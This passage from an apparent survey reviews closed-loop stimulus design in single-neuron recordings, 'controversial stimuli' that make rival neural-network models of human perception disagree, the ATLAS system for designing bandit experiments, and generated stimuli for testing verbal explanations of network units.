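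The main practical advantage Guo claims for the variance rule is speed. With five mechanisms and ten experiments, scoring every experiment took 2.9 microseconds, compared with 129 microseconds for EIG. With 100 mechanisms and 200 experiments, it took 10.4 microseconds, compared with 57.7 milliseconds, a ratio of more than 5,500. These times exclude making the predictions and running the experiments. For automated explanations, those steps would take far longer than the 58 milliseconds of EIG scoring, since 100 explanations and 200 texts require 20,000 predictions from a simulator. Yes-or-no predictions also make EIG quick to compute, because the integral becomes a sum of two terms. A research group would therefore have little reason to prefer the variance rule for speed alone, though its breakdown by pairs might still be helpful.

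All of Guo's tasks included the true mechanism among the candidates, and the method cannot recover if it is missing. Box–Hill has the same limitation. *GPdoemd* (2018), which describes a software package for designing such experiments, points out that the procedure ranks the models against one another and in effect keeps the least inaccurate. Because the probabilities must add up to one, they will favour some model however badly all of them fit. In the "can't" example, a feature that responded to the letters "can" before an apostrophe would produce the same two silences, and the probability of the suffix explanation would still rise to 90%. *GPdoemd* also describes a stopping rule that avoids this by letting the experimenter discard every model.

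## Recording sessions that fit and compare models of a single neuron

Neuroscientists who record from a living neuron face the same problem as the chemists, but their time is limited because the cell eventually dies or the electrode loses contact with it. They place an electrode in or beside the neuron, present sounds, images or electric currents, and record its spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to one another. Most researchers collect their data first and compare models afterwards. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, point out that these researchers may learn which stimulus would have separated two models only after they can no longer test it on that cell.

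A closed-loop experiment moves the analysis into the session:

1. Present a stimulus and record the response.
2. Update the model, or the competing models, with that response.
3. Compute which stimulus would be most useful next, present it, and start again.

The most useful stimulus depends on the experimenter's aim. Suppose a neuron in the auditory system responds best to tones near 4 kHz. An experimenter might want to find the tone that excites the neuron most, to measure its preferred frequency precisely, or to rule out a rival model in which it responds equally to every high tone. The spike probabilities in the table are invented. The first two models are bell-shaped curves that differ only in where they peak.

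| Tone | Peak at 4.0 kHz | Peak at 4.1 kHz | Rival: any high tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 kHz | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 4.5 kHz | 55% | 65% | 90% |
| 5.5 kHz | 1% | 2% | 90% |

The 4.0 kHz tone excites the neuron most, but all three models predict nearly the same response to it. At 4.5 kHz, a small shift in the peak changes the chance of a spike by about ten percentage points, so it is the best of these tones for measuring the preferred frequency. The 5.5 kHz tone is the best for testing the rival model, because a single trial without a spike is strong evidence against that model.

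### Searching for the strongest response

The classical aim is to find the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most. In the simplest search, a computer makes small changes to a stimulus and keeps those that raise the firing rate. This search can stop at a stimulus that is better than its close variants but not the best overall. A genetic algorithm starts with many stimuli, keeps the more effective ones, recombines their properties at random and repeats. DiMattina and Zhang describe how Connor and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find three-dimensional shapes that excite neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Most possible shapes have no effect on these neurons, so testing them systematically would have been impractical. The shapes tested in the search were also varied enough for the researchers to fit models that predicted responses to other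 shapes.

The winning stimulus alone only partly describes the neuron, for much the same reasons that top-activating examples do. The neuron may respond equally to a family of stimuli, but the search returns only one. That stimulus may also reflect the limits of the equipment. DiMattina and Zhang proved that in a layered network where every unit's output rises with its input and no layer is larger than the one before, the response has no peak inside the range of allowed stimuli (given some technical conditions on the connections). The strongest response therefore lies at the edge of the range, for instance at the highest contrast the screen can produce.

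Weaker responses can reveal more about the mechanism. One experiment in their review tested how locust sound receptors combine tones. The researchers played two or three tones together and adjusted the loudness of each to find the combinations that gave the same firing rate. For two tones, these combinations lay on an ellipse, as expected if a receptor adds up the tones' energies, which grow with the square of the amplitude. They would have lain on a straight line if it added up the amplitudes.

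### Choosing stimuli to estimate one model

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, calculated how much an experimenter gains by always presenting the stimulus expected to give the most information about the parameters of a single model, such as the preferred frequency in the example above.

After many trials, the precision of an estimate depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the response depends on the parameter. If a neuron spikes with probability f, the Fisher information about its preferred frequency is

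I = (slope of f)² / [f(1 − f)]

At the peak of the bell curve the slope is zero, so a tone there provides no information about small shifts. In the invented example, I is 4.8 per trial at 4.5 kHz and 0.36 at 5.5 kHz. After N trials, the variance of the estimate is about 1/(N × I), so 100 tones at 4.5 kHz would locate the peak with a standard error of about 0.05 kHz. Tones drawn at random provide the average of I over all the tones instead of its maximum. If the average were a quarter of the maximum, random tones would take four times as many trials for the same precision.

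Paninski proved that, in the long run, choosing stimuli to maximise information is never less efficient than drawing them at random from a fixed distribution, and is usually more efficient. He also stressed that maximising a cell's firing rate often minimises what an experimenter can expect to learn about the cell. His proof assumes that one of the models under study describes the neuron correctly, and that some smoothness conditions hold, which he expects to be true in most experiments.

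Paninski gives two examples of what can go wrong without those conditions. In one, a cell has two unknown thresholds, and testing the first is always expected to be more informative than testing the second. Because the thresholds are perfectly sharp, the estimate of the first can always be made more precise, so the experimenter never tests the second. In the other, the cell has infinitely many unknown properties. Testing a new one is always more informative than retesting an old one, so the experimenter never measures any of them well. Random stimuli would eventually succeed in both cases, and he suggests mixing in some random trials.

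The practical obstacle was speed, since the computer has to find the best stimulus between one trial and the next. Lewi, Butera and Paninski, in *Real-time adaptive information-theoretic optimization of neurophysiology experiments*, solved this for a generalised linear model, in which the firing rate is the exponential of a weighted sum of the stimulus and the cell's recent spikes. For an image, there is one weight per pixel. They approximate the current knowledge of the weights by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C. Leaving out the recent spikes, the best next stimulus x is then the one that maximises

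F(x) = exp(xᵀμ + ½xᵀCx) · xᵀCx

The first factor is the expected firing rate, and the second is the uncertainty about the weighted sum that determines it. The method therefore favours stimuli that should excite the cell strongly and whose effect is still hard to predict. Strong responses are informative in this model because the slope of the exponential keeps rising with the rate, so this preference does not conflict with Paninski's warning about high firing rates. The rising slope also means that the method needs a cap on contrast, since a stronger stimulus would otherwise always score higher.

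Choosing a stimulus with 100 components took about 15 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the time grew roughly with the square of the number of components. In a simulation of a visual neuron with 825 weights, the estimates approached the true values about ten times as fast with chosen images as with random ones.

The gain on real data was smaller. Lewi, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Automating the design of informative sequences of sensory stimuli*, used recordings from 11 neurons in the auditory midbrain of zebra finches that had heard birdsong and artificial noise. Their algorithm chose the order in which a model with 1,589 parameters received 50-millisecond segments of the recorded data. With a shuffled order, the model needed about three times as much data to predict new responses equally well. For individual neurons the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 6.3 on birdsong and from 2.0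 to 4.8 on noise. Because the test replayed old recordings, the algorithm could pick only sounds that the birds had already heard. Lewi and colleagues expect a larger gain in a live experiment with a free choice of sounds, though the algorithm would then also have to handle delays and tiring cells, which a replay does not test.

A well-estimated model can still fail on other kinds of stimuli. In *Effective Stimuli for Constructing Reliable Neuron Models*, Druckmann, Berger and colleagues (2011) injected currents into cortical neurons and fitted detailed models of the ion channels in the cell membrane. The currents were steps that switch on and stay constant, ramps that rise steadily, or irregular noise like the input a neuron might receive in the brain. Each training set totaled eight seconds. The experiment wasn't adaptive, but it shows how much the choice of stimulus matters.

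| Models fitted to | Error on steps | Error on ramps | Spike-timing score on a second noise current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.74 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| Ramps | 2.38 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Steps and ramps | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Noise | 2.58 | 2.92 | 0.95 |

The errors are in units of the variation between repeated recordings, and a timing score of 1 is a perfect match. Models fitted to noise predicted the spikes evoked by a different noise current very well but were far off on simple steps. An experimenter who had used only noise would not have seen this problem. Models fitted to steps and ramps together predicted well everywhere, although neurons don't receive such currents in their natural setting.

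### Fitting the rivals, then separating them

To compare two models fairly, an experimenter has to fit both, because the right model with bad parameters can do worse than a wrong model with good ones. Random stimuli may not be enough to fit them. DiMattina and Zhang simulated a small circuit in which an output neuron receives inhibition from a second cell that responds to a broad area. Random patterns also excited the inhibitory cell, so the output neuron used only the lower part of its S-shaped response curve, which closely resembles an exponential. On an exponential, doubling the neuron's output weight and lowering its baseline by the right amount leaves every response unchanged. Estimates from different random data sets therefore scattered along a curve of equivalent solutions. Patterns designed for estimation drove the neuron over its full range and yielded the true values.

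DiMattina and Zhang's two-stage method, first published in 2011, uses this kind of design to fit the candidate models before comparing them. In the first stage, the computer takes the models in turn and presents the stimulus that would best estimate each one's parameters. In the second, it presents stimuli on which the fitted models disagree. For two models with normally distributed noise, the method's likelihood criterion is equivalent to Hunter and Reiner's rule, which chooses the stimulus with the largest squared difference between the two predictions. The method can also choose stimuli by the expected information gain about which model is right.

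They tested the procedure on a simulated neuron that adds the outputs of two subunits, each of which responds to a striped pattern in a 12-by-12-pixel image. They compared this additive model with one that multiplies the outputs, and chose between them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

After the first stage, the criterion selected the additive model in only about half the experiments, no better than chance. After 500 more stimuli designed to separate the two models, it selected the correct one in 24 of 25 simulated experiments. Adding stimuli designed for estimation instead helped only moderately, and adding random stimuli did not help at all. Twenty-five runs is few, and one of the candidate models was exactly right, which a real experimenter cannot count on, but the difference between the three kinds of stimuli is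 large.

In their review, DiMattina and Zhang found very little work on single neurons in living animals that had optimised stimuli in real time to compare models. Some groups had generated stimuli during a session to check a single model. To compare models, a laboratory has to fit several of them and search for the critical stimulus while the recording runs, and computers had only recently become fast enough for this. An auditory project had begun to use the two-stage method to distinguish two models of how neurons in the primate inferior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, process sound frequencies.

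### Designed light for a light-sensitive protein

Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues ran such a comparison on living cells in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control* (2026). The cells came from a rat pituitary tumour line and carried channelrhodopsin, a protein that opens a channel in the cell membrane under blue light. Researchers put such proteins, called opsins, into cells to control them with light. The experimenters could vary only the brightness of a lamp and measure only the total current through the membrane.

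Three published models describe how the protein reacts. The simplest has four parameters and three states: open, closed, and closed but temporarily unable to open. The second has nine parameters, two open states, and two closed states. The third has 11 parameters and six states, including intermediate states that a closed channel must pass through before it opens.

In each round, the computer fits two of the models to the latest recording and then designs a light signal u(t) that maximises

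J(u) = ∫ [(Y₁(t) − Y₂(t))² − C(u)] dt

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the currents the two models predict and C(u) is a penalty. Part of the penalty discourages very bright light, which could heat and damage the cell. Another part discourages resemblance to the previous five signals, because without it the procedure tended to get stuck on near-identical ones. The rule is again Hunter and Reiner's, with an entire light signal in place of one experimental setting.

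Simulations showed that the usual test, in which the light switches on, stays constant and switches off, is inadequate. When the three-state model generated the data, the four-state model fitted the response so closely that the two curves overlapped. Under the designed light, the four-state model could no longer match the response. Pagnier and colleagues then generated data from each model in turn and compared every pair of candidates, with ten random starting points each. In every pair that included the model that had generated the data, that model had the lower average error, but in one case the margin was negligible. With data from the six-state model, the errors were 0.718 for the six-state model and 0.725 for the four-state model, and both varied by more than 1 between runs.

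In the laboratory, the researchers first compared the four-state and six-state models over 100 rounds. The four-state model's error fell faster, and by the end it predicted the measured current very well. The computer made these predictions before fitting the models to the new recording, so they were real tests. The final signal flickered quickly. In the four-state model, a closed channel can open at once and follow such changes, whereas the intermediate states slow the six-state model down. The comparison between the three-state and four-state models ended early, when the researchers lost the cell after about 46 rounds. By then, the four-state model's error had fallen, while the three-state model's had hardly changed.

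These two runs favour the four-state model for this protein in these cells. They do not show how much time the designed signals saved, since there was no parallel run with random light. The search for parameters and signals can stop at a local optimum, so a model might lose because the computer fitted it badly. The procedure compares only two models at a time, so a larger set would need repeated comparisons that each eliminate one model. These would have to fit within the life of one cell or be spread over several cells, which may differ.

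### When no single stimulus is enough

Some hypotheses disagree about how a neuron's response depends on the whole mix of stimuli in a task. One such dispute is whether sensory neurons represent uncertainty by encoding the likelihood or the posterior. The likelihood is how well each possible state of the world explains the current input, and the posterior combines the likelihood with how common each state is.

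A blurred pattern might be twice as probable if an object tilts left as if it tilts right. If both tilts are equally common, the posterior is also two to one for left, and the two hypotheses make the same prediction. If the experimenter makes right-tilting objects four times as common, the likelihood ratio stays at two to one for left, but the posterior becomes two to one for right. A sharp image would be less useful because, with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to one for left, the posterior would still be 250 to one for left, and the neurons would have to be very precise for anyone to notice the difference.

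The experimenter therefore has to design a distribution of stimuli with unequal frequencies and enough blur for those frequencies to matter. One way to score a distribution is to calculate how much better a decoder would read the neurons' activity if it were built on the right hypothesis rather than the wrong one. The measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, applied to the whole task rather than a single trial.

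### Time, drift and the wrong models

A neuron's response to the same input varies, so researchers spend much of a session repeating inputs. Pagnier and colleagues played every light signal five times, with two seconds between presentations, and averaged the currents. The zebra finches heard 30 sounds of about two seconds, ten times each, with silences of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to let the neuron recover. This takes at least 16 minutes per neuron. Researchers don't need to repeat inputs to a language model, which can process thousands of texts in that time.

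Testing also changes the cell. Neurons respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, which is a problem for a search that narrows to similar stimuli. DiMattina and Zhang suggest mixing in random stimuli, although this requires extra trials. Slow changes in the animal's health or attention are a separate problem. Lewi, Butera and Paninski's real-time algorithm allows for them by adding a little uncertainty to every weight after each trial, so that older responses gradually count for less. Its model can also include the effect of recent spikes.

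The computation for each new stimulus has to finish before that stimulus is due. Milliseconds per stimulus are fast enough for many experiments, but the spike detector and the stimulus generator must then work as one system, which many laboratories would find hard to build. Stimuli chosen one instant at a time also tend to be choppy and unlike natural sounds. The songbird study therefore tested less frequent updates in a simulation, redesigning the random distribution from which the sounds were drawn. Updating the distribution about every half second still worked better than keeping it fixed, but updating it only every five seconds brought no major improvement.

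These methods depend on having reasonable models to begin with. DiMattina and Zhang note that models simple enough to fit during a session are often inaccurate, while more realistic ones are often too hard to fit. An efficient experiment can hide this problem. The threefold saving in the songbird data measures how quickly one type of model approached its own best fit, and it would look the same even if that best fit were poor. In the opsin simulations, a model that had not generated the data sometimes reached a fairly small error, so it could have been selected if the true model had not been among the candidates. Five hundred stimuli designed to separate addition from multiplication may be of little use if the neuron does neither. Random stimuli are slower for any particular comparison, but a researcher can return to them years later to test a model that nobody had thought of at the time.

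## Stimuli built to make rival models disagree

Neuroscientists also use artificial neural networks as models of human perception, but these models are hard to tell apart with ordinary images. Two networks trained on the same labelled photographs will mostly agree about similar photographs, even if they rely on different clues. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture, since owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Such a network could be very accurate without recognising animals as people do.

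A controversial stimulus is an input selected or synthesised so that rival models respond to it differently. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and another as a 7, the digit people report seeing will count against at least one of the networks.

### Handwritten digits

Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. All but one misclassified fewer than 1.5% of the test images. They differed mainly in how they reach a decision:

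- Six were discriminative networks, which learn to map an image directly to a label. They included two ordinary convolutional networks (one also trained on letters, scrambled images and other non-digits), a capsule network, a predictive coding network, and two networks hardened against small changes designed to fool them.
- One reused the capsule network but chose the digit that gave the best reconstruction of the image.
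- Two were generative models, which represent what images of each digit look like and choose the digit that accounts best for the image. The simpler one compares pixels with the training examples. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) has a separate network for each digit and searches for the version of that digit closest to the image.

Each network gave every digit its own probability, so it could detect several digits in an image or none. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, the researchers maximised

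c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability network A gives to the presence of a 7 in image x. Because the score is the smallest of the four terms, all four have to be high. Suppose A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, while B gives 0.90 to a 3 and 0.20 to a 7. The terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. For an ordinary 7 that both networks recognise with a probability of 0.99, the score is at most 0.01. Golan and colleagues would ideally have used expected information gain, but found it hard to apply to such complex networks without strong assumptions.

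The synthesis went as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Estimate how small changes to the pixels would affect the score.
3. Change the image in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.
4. If the final score is below 0.85, start again from new noise, up to five times. Discard images that never reach 0.75.

Starting from noise ensures that any recognisable shape in the result comes from the networks and not from a picture the experimenter supplied. Nine networks form 36 pairs, and each pair has 90 possible combinations of target digits.

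The researchers chose 20 images per pair, 720 in all, and mixed them with 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, thirty people rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present. They could give high ratings to several digits or zero to all of them, and received no feedback. A network's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

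| Network | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| Convolutional, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Predictive coding | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.921 |
| Capsule | 0.541 | 0.439 | 0.921 |
| Hardened, many tiny pixel changes | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Hardened, limited total change | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Capsule with reconstruction | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
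| Generative, pixel comparison | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Generative, ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |

On ordinary digits, seven of the networks scored between 0.89 and 0.92, a spread too small to give much evidence about which is most like a person. On controversial images, scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.67 and the ranking changed. ABS scored highest, though it had scored lower than every discriminative network on ordinary digits.

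Even ABS, with a correlation of 0.699, explained only about half the variation in one person's ratings. Some of the rest is disagreement between people, which no single model could predict, so the researchers estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given that disagreement. They calculated its lower bound by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. That average did significantly better than any of the nine networks.

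When both networks in a pair were ordinary discriminative ones, the image usually looked like meaningless texture to people, although one network detected a 7 with high confidence and the other a 3. When one of the pair was generative or used reconstruction, the image almost always looked like the digit that network was meant to detect. Presumably a discriminative network can detect its digit from faint patterns, and the visible shape appears because the other network needs more than that.

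Golan and colleagues checked other explanations for the success of ABS. Ten separate convolutional networks, one per digit, did no better than a single one, so having a separate network for each digit is not enough to explain it. Digit classifiers built on a network that had first learned to recognise objects in photographs also did worse than ABS. Golan and colleagues made these checks mostly by visually comparing new controversial images, and did not run a new experiment on people.

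A second experiment tested seven networks and 60 people on small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects. A hybrid network, trained both to classify images and to model what they look like, had the best overall score, 0.434. On controversial images alone it scored 0.351, not significantly better than two hardened networks at 0.340 and 0.337. A conventional network pretrained on a large photograph collection had the highest score on ordinary photographs, 0.894, but scored only 0.166 on controversial images.

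### Adversarial examples and maximum differentiation

An adversarial example is an input that makes a model give a wrong answer, typically a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. To create one, an attacker needs to know the right answer and usually assumes that a small change does not alter it. Larger changes can break this assumption, because an altered 3 may really look like a 7. To create a controversial stimulus, a researcher does not need to know the right answer, only to find an input on which the models disagree. The researcher then asks people which model was wrong.

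If two classifiers disagree on an image, at least one must be wrong, so the image is an adversarial example for at least one of them. But some adversarial examples fool both models in the same way, and a search for disagreement will never find these.

An earlier method, maximum differentiation competition, compares models that produce a single number, such as the perceived quality of an image. Wang and Simoncelli published it in 2008. As Golan and colleagues describe it, the experimenter starts from a source image and changes it in four ways:

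| Model A's output | Model B's output |
|---|---|
| raise | hold fixed |
| lower | hold fixed |
| hold fixed | raise |
| hold fixed | lower |

Model B predicts no difference in quality between the images in the first two rows, so it is wrong if people see a clear one. If they see none, model A is wrong. A controversial stimulus is instead a single image that pushes two models towards opposite answers. It can involve many categories and need not stay close to a natural picture. Like image quality, a unit's activation is a single number, so maximum differentiation may be the closer template for testing two explanations of a unit. A test would vary the text so that one explanation's prediction changes and the other's does not.

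### Three sets of faces

The digit study took networks two at a time and gave each image its own score. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, designed a whole set of stimuli at once to separate six models of how people judge the similarity of faces. All six used the same architecture, VGG-16, and differed only in their training:

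| Training task | Training images |
|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Photographs of objects |
| Identify people | Photographs of faces |
| Identify people | Synthetic faces |
| Compress and reconstruct the image | Photographs of faces |
| Compress and reconstruct the image | Synthetic faces |
| Recover the 3D shape and texture behind the image (inverse rendering) | Synthetic faces |

The distance between a network's internal activations for two faces is its prediction of how different they look. Participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs on a scale from identical to maximally different. Each stimulus set had 12 such trials, and 30 people judged each set. The three sets contained synthetic faces from the same generator, which describes each face with 398 numbers for shape and texture.

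For the random set, the researchers drew 144 faces and paired them at random. For the systematic set, they adjusted the faces so that the pairs in every trial ran evenly from identical to as different as the generator's limits allowed. For the controversial set, they used gradients to adjust the faces to maximise

U = Σ p(m) f(own fit of m − best rival's fit to m)

Each network m is assumed in turn to be the true model, with probability p(m), here one sixth. Its own fit is the correlation between its predictions and those of a second copy trained from a different random start. The rival's fit is how well the best of the other five networks predicts the same data. The second copy matters because a stimulus set tuned to the peculiarities of one copy would separate the networks in simulation but not in an experiment.

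The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) makes the search focus on networks that are still easy to confuse. Raising a network's advantage from −0.1 to 0.2 improves f by about 2.6, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 improves it by less than 0.05. The search also allowed any layer of a network to be the one that matches people, so it did not use faces just to distinguish neighbouring layers of the same network.

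No network was significantly better than all the others on the random and systematic sets. The inverse rendering network beat the other five on the controversial set, and again on a second controversial set that started from different faces.

The systematic set is the kind a careful experimenter might design, and participants agreed closely with one another on it, but all six networks also came near the noise ceiling. Two faces that are far apart in the generator's space differ in shape, texture and colour together, so a network that compares pixels and one that compares 3D shape put the pairs in roughly the same order. Random faces have the same problem. The controversial set separated these properties. In an invented example, one pair differs mostly in skin texture and another mostly in jaw shape, so networks that weigh those properties differently rank the pairs differently.

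Golan and colleagues therefore use accuracy on a controversial set to compare models, not to measure how good a model is overall. They also note that the inverse-rendering model had an unfair advantage, because it had learned to reverse the generator that produced the test faces.

A larger experiment confirmed this concern. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, tested the same six kinds of network against similarity judgments from 864 people. They used 12 random and 12 controversial sets for each of three types of face.

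| Type of face | Best with random sets | Best with controversial sets |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, facing forward | No significant differences | Four networks, all ahead of identification and reconstruction trained on synthetic faces |
| Synthetic, heads turned | Inverse rendering, identification (synthetic), reconstruction (photographs) | Inverse rendering, reconstruction (photographs) |
| Photorealistic | Identification (photographs) | Identification (photographs), object recognition |

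The inverse-rendering model was no longer the sole best performer, even on forward-facing synthetic faces. When results were pooled over all conditions, it tied with the object-recognition model and the identification model trained on photographs. Which model performed best in 2022 therefore depended partly on the choice of faces, and two controversial sets from one generator could not have shown this.

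The larger experiment also shows that controversial stimuli are not always necessary. Random photorealistic faces varied enough to put one network significantly ahead of the other five. Within each type of face, optimising the stimuli mostly widened existing differences. On turned heads, the gap between inverse rendering and reconstruction trained on synthetic faces grew from 0.07 to 0.31 on a transformed correlation scale.

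### ATLAS: rivals that come from the data

In the digit and face studies, the researchers chose the candidate models before the experiment. Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (*ATLAS*, Google DeepMind, 2026) had a program generate new candidates after every experiment. They tested the system on simulated learners with known mechanisms to check whether it found the right mechanism.

The learners play a bandit task, a standard experiment on learning from reward. At each step the learner chooses one of two actions and either receives a reward or doesn't. An experiment is a table of zeros and ones that fixes in advance which actions would be rewarded at which steps. Éltető and colleagues used two learners:

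- A Q-learning agent keeps a value for each action and, after choosing one, moves that value 10% of the way towards the reward received. An action worth 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1. The agent tends to choose the action with the higher value.
- A leaky actor-critic agent keeps a running average of recent rewards. It strengthens its preference for an action when the reward exceeds that average and weakens it when the reward falls short. All preferences fade by 5% per step.

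ATLAS begins with the results of two random experiments and then repeats a cycle:

1. Train 128 small networks on all the data so far. These "disentangled" recurrent networks pay a penalty for every piece of information they keep or pass on, so they tend to end up with a few internal variables and few connections between them. The strength of the penalty varies, which yields both simple and complex candidates.
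2. Select a small ensemble, in the published examples two networks, favouring those that predict held-out data well.
3. Design the experiment on which the ensemble disagrees most.
4. Run it once on the learner and add the result to the data.

The disagreement score for an experiment D is

S(D) = the average of (ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ) over all ordered pairs of different models i and j

where ℓᵢⱼ is the average log probability that model j gives to a sequence of choices simulated from model i. The score is high when each model finds its own behaviour much more probable than the other models do. Take a single choice for which one model picks the left action 90% of the time and the other 50%. The difference is 0.37 nats when the first model generates the choice and 0.51 when the second does, so the score is 0.44.

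Éltető and colleagues call this score an approximation to expected information gain. But the average of ℓᵢᵢ − ℓᵢⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, so the score is proportional to the Box–Hill criterion with equal model probabilities and, like that criterion, has no upper limit.

ATLAS starts with a random table, flips one entry at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score. It does this from 128 starting tables and keeps the best result. For two Q-learning agents that differ only in learning speed, the best table first rewards one action, then both, then only the other, then both, then the first again. Each block ends at about the time the two agents' behaviour has become similar. A few steps break the pattern, such as one missing reward in a rewarded block, because a single surprise changes a fast learner's behaviour more than a slow learner's.

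One comparison condition gave rewards at random, with a 50% chance at every step. The other used a design common in psychology laboratories, in which each action's chance of reward drifts up and down over time. In every condition, the researchers fitted the same kind of network to the resulting data and checked whether its internal variables and connections matched the learner's.

| Source of experiments | Q-learning: experiments until every run had the right structure | Leaky actor-critic |
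|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100 | 100 |
| Random rewards | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drifting rewards | 1,000 | never |

The models also had to predict choices in 1,296 new experiments. After 100 ATLAS experiments, they did almost as well as after 1,000 random ones. The new experiments all used drifting rewards, which should, if anything, have favoured the laboratory design. A third measure was how well the learner's internal states could be translated into the model's and back. On this measure, 100 ATLAS experiments were as good as about 500 random ones for Q-learning.

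Replacing the sparse networks in the ensemble with ordinary recurrent networks made little difference. The designed experiments looked much less orderly, but sparse networks fitted to the resulting data recovered the learners about equally well, though their predictions were slightly worse. The efficiency therefore seems to come mainly from choosing experiments on which the models disagree, and much less from the models being interpretable.

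One reason for caution is that both learners were simple and earlier work had already shown that this type of network can represent them, so the right answer was within reach from the start. Another is that the savings exclude computation. One cycle took 30 to 60 minutes, or two to four days for 100 cycles, with over 1,000 processors working on eight runs in parallel. That much computation is worthwhile if it replaces sessions with an animal, but not if each experiment only means running a sentence through a language model.

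### The method in 2026

A review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, announced in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), brings this work together. It covers both designing controversial stimuli and selecting them from existing material, and connects the approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design. The method has been extended from images to language. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues produced hundreds of sentence pairs in which two language models assign the higher probability to different sentences. They created some pairs by optimisation, found others in a corpus, and compared nine models.

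The digit study proposed improvements for future work, including replacing its hand-made score with a design for the whole stimulus set and adapting the stimuli as responses come in. The face studies have done a version of the first, but they did not adapt their stimuli, since every set was complete before the first participant saw it. ATLAS adapts after every result, but so far only with simulated learners.

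### Are synthetic stimuli a fair test?

One objection is that a digit classifier was not designed for optimised noise, so its outputs on such images are irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a physicist would not reject a law of springs because it fails when a spring is stretched until it snaps.

The right test depends on what the model is supposed to explain. If the claim is only that a network labels ordinary digits as people do, ordinary digits are the right test, and most of the nine networks passed it. But Golan and colleagues asked whether a network recognises digits the way people do. People can easily report that a patch of texture contains no digit, and a model of their vision should predict this too. Networks also make a prediction for any image, as Golan, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, so there is always something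 to test.

This is a good reply, but the two kinds of stimuli still aren't interchangeable. ABS ranked first overall in the digit study partly because 720 of the 820 images were controversial. On the 100 ordinary digits, it ranked eighth out of nine. In the published version, Golan and colleagues treat the two rankings as complementary, and reporting both seems better than relying on a single average.

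People's responses to strange images can also depend on the instructions. In pilot tests for the object experiment, some people gave a rating of zero to every image that wasn't a natural photograph. The researchers then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one object and offered a bonus for detecting difficult objects. This produced usable ratings, but it may have encouraged people to find objects in noise.

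A researcher can avoid much of the problem by restricting the search. Guo and colleagues limited the shape and texture of the synthetic faces, added a face detector's score to the objective for the photorealistic ones, and discarded sets with visible flaws. The resulting faces still separated the networks better than random faces did. However, the restriction also rules out stimuli on which the models might disagree even more.

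### When every model is wrong

The other objection is that disagreement between two models doesn't show whether either is right. Kriegeskorte concedes this in an interview with the Zuckerman Institute, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, saying that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong." No network reached the noise ceiling in the digit study, the object experiment, or the larger face study, where controversial faces widened the gap between the best networks and the ceiling.

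These failures were visible only because the experiments allowed for them. Participants could rate every digit at zero. If they had been forced to choose between 3 and 7, each patch of texture would have counted as a vote for one of two wrong networks. The noise ceiling revealed failures across the whole experiment by showing how much better a model could have done. Box–Hill probabilities would not have revealed them, because they only rank the candidates against one another.

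A failed comparison can still yield specific inputs that the next model has to handle, such as textures in which a discriminative network detects a 7 and people detect nothing. It can also show which property of the models brings them closer to people. Kriegeskorte thinks that some models are clearly less wrong than others, and that the digit results point to a role for generative computation in human vision. The face results suggest caution about that kind of inference, because the least wrong network changed with the type of face. It is probably safer to draw conclusions from what the three best networks had in common. Each learned to respond to the underlying face or object and to discount changes in viewpoint and lighting.

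Errors that all the candidates share are harder to find. If every network depends on the same misleading clue, they will agree wherever it appears, and a search for disagreement will pass over those images. Ordinary or random stimuli give at least some chance of finding these shared errors.

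## Generated stimuli that test verbal descriptions of a unit

The rival models compared so far were formulas or networks, which produce a number for any input. An automated explanation is only a phrase, such as "food preparation", so it needs translating into predictions. One way is to have a generative model write texts or draw pictures that fit the phrase, and then measure whether the unit responds to them.

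*CoSy* (2024) applies this idea to neurons in image networks. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the explanation, and the method compares the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on control photographs of random subjects. *LINE* (2026) also uses this test and gives two scores. AUC is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control photograph does. MAD is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

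### Stories written for one spot in the brain

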